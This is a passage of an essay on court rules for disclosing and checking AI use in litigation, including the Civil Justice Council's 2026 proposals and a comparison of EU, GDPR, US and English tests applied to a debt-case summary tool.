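Lawyers' duties usually apply to the finished document. Under Rule 11 of the American Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. The rule long predates language models and applies whichever tool she used. Some judges have also required certificates about AI. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative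 AI or that someone had checked its output. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate for appeals but dropped it in 2024 after public comment.

English courts also expect lawyers to check AI output against authoritative sources, as the High Court made clear in *Ayinde* in 2025. Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom* describes a stricter 2026 order in the tax case *Elden*. After receiving an argument with inaccurate case summaries, the tribunal told the appellant to attach the full judgments, quote from them directly and confirm that each statement of fact, summary and reference had been checked.

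England may soon add rules that depend on what AI contributed. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body on the civil courts, issued a final report with 15 recommendations on 29 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The recommendations aren't rules yet and don't cover judges' own use of AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) reports that they treat different documents differently.

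| Document | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Statement by a witness of fact | The witness declares that AI has not generated or influenced its substance |
| Expert report | The expert declares any use that did, with enough detail for others to test it |
| Claims and written arguments | No declaration, but a named lawyer takes responsibility |
| Translation | A professional human translator certifies it |

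The word "influenced" makes the witness rule unusually broad. The council's earlier proposal covered only generating content, which included rephrasing it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Update On Consultation Responses* (2026) reports that respondents were worried about uses of AI that aren't immediately apparent. Under the final version, AI can influence a statement without writing any of it, by affecting what the witness selects or how she evaluates it. By contrast, a notice that Canada's Federal Court updated in 2024 requires parties to declare content that AI created, but not changes that AI suggested and a person then made.

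Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee who has AI turn her notes on a failed software project into a polished account. All the facts are hers, but the AI may have chosen which events to stress or strengthened a causal claim. Checking the text for mistakes wouldn't show whether it had. The proposal therefore protects testimony better than a rule about who typed the words. But a witness would have to vouch for something she may be unable to know, as may have been true of the judge who said that the COMPAS score had made no difference.

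### Does disclosure still inform anyone?

Word processors, search engines and legal databases now include AI, so a judge learns less and less from a lawyer's general declaration that they used it. Suppose 5% of briefs written with AI contain a false citation, compared with 1% of the others. If a fifth of all briefs involve AI, the overall rate is 1.8%, and a declaration raises the judge's estimate of the risk from 1.8% to 5%. If 95% involve AI, a declaration raises the estimate only from 4.8% to 5%, which barely helps the judge decide which briefs to check.

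General declarations may also make careful lawyers look suspect, and a lawyer can honestly declare her use of AI without checking anything it produced. The Civil Justice Council rejected general declarations outside witness and expert evidence, and decided against making parties name their AI tools or ask permission to use them.

The arithmetic understates the case for disclosure, because a declaration does more than sort briefs. Signing one may prompt a lawyer to check the work, and it is easier to punish a false declaration than to prove carelessness. Opposing lawyers can also use details that a simple "yes" leaves out. If they know software chose ten pages from a file of 55, they know to look at the other 45. An expert's method is part of the evidence, so hiding it would make cross-examination much harder.

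Disclosure by courts raises the same problem. A judge's published reasons may not be enough, even though a party can appeal if they are wrong, because the judge can't discuss a page that neither she nor her clerk saw. If the court added a short note that software had selected the pages, the losing party would know to check the ones it left out.

It is therefore more useful to ask what AI did than whether someone used it. A statement that a person has checked every reference, like the one in *Elden*, also stays useful however common AI becomes, because it doesn't depend on the tool and can be shown to be false.

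### One label under five tests

The debt case shows how far the tests diverge when the same file is put before different courts. The first is a European court where the AI Act's duties already apply. Page 41 of the file shows the payment of March 2018 and the cancelled late fee of March 2019. A summary could list these as "March 2018: payment; March 2019: credit", or it could give only "Last payment: March 2019", which would put the buyer's claim in time. The second version is shorter and easier to use, but it settles the legal question by treating the cancelled fee as a payment.

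Under the AI Act, a bare chronology of the evidence falls outside the high-risk entry for courts. Labelling a credit as the last payment goes further, because it settles what the credit means. A tool that must always name one last payment will sometimes have to decide what a payment is, although it merely extracts a date when a file has only one possible payment. The Act classifies a product by its intended purpose, before it receives any file, so this tool should probably count as high-risk in a court. The entry wouldn't apply if the buyer's law firm used it.

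Under the GDPR, the label might itself be the decision about the debtor if clerks grant judgment in almost every case where it marks the claim as filed in time. It would not be if the clerks routinely open page 41 and correct the date.

*Loomis* is about sentencing, so it applies here only by analogy. The analogy is awkward because a judge can support a sentence with several independent reasons, while the time limit depends only on the date of the last payment, so whatever supplies that date is determinative. Satisfying the spirit of the ruling requires someone to establish the date from the account history without relying on the label.

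English judges could use the summary, as long as they also read the documents. Reading them would reveal the mistake to a judge who understood the entry, but a judge who reads all 55 pages may save little time. The Civil Justice Council's proposal would set a stricter rule for witnesses in English courts. If the buyer's employee took the date from the summary, AI influenced the substance of her statement, and she couldn't honestly sign the declaration it would require. The buyer's lawyer could put the same date in the claim without mentioning AI.

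| Test | What it depends on | Result for "Last payment: March 2019" |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The intended task and user | Probably high-risk in a court, outside the entry in a law firm |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | How strongly people draw on the output | Possibly a decision, if clerks almost always follow it |
| *Loomis*, by analogy | Other reasons for the result | Not enough unless someone confirms the date independently |
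| English judicial guidance | The judge's own reading | Allowed if she reads the documents |
| Proposed English witness rule | AI's effect on the statement | The witness can't sign |

A test based on the task is the easiest to apply in advance, but it gives the same result for a court that checks every label and one that checks none. Rules about human involvement are easy to write but hard to enforce, because a signature doesn't show whether the review took four seconds or four minutes. The tool's actual influence is closest to what matters to the debtor, but it can change from month to month as staff get busier or trust the tool more, and the maker can't know it when selling the tool.

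The tests could be combined, with the task determining which tools a court has to monitor and the court's own records showing how much those tools influence its decisions. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. For the debt cases, a useful log would show whether the clerk opened page 41 before accepting the date, and how often clerks who opened that page changed the date.
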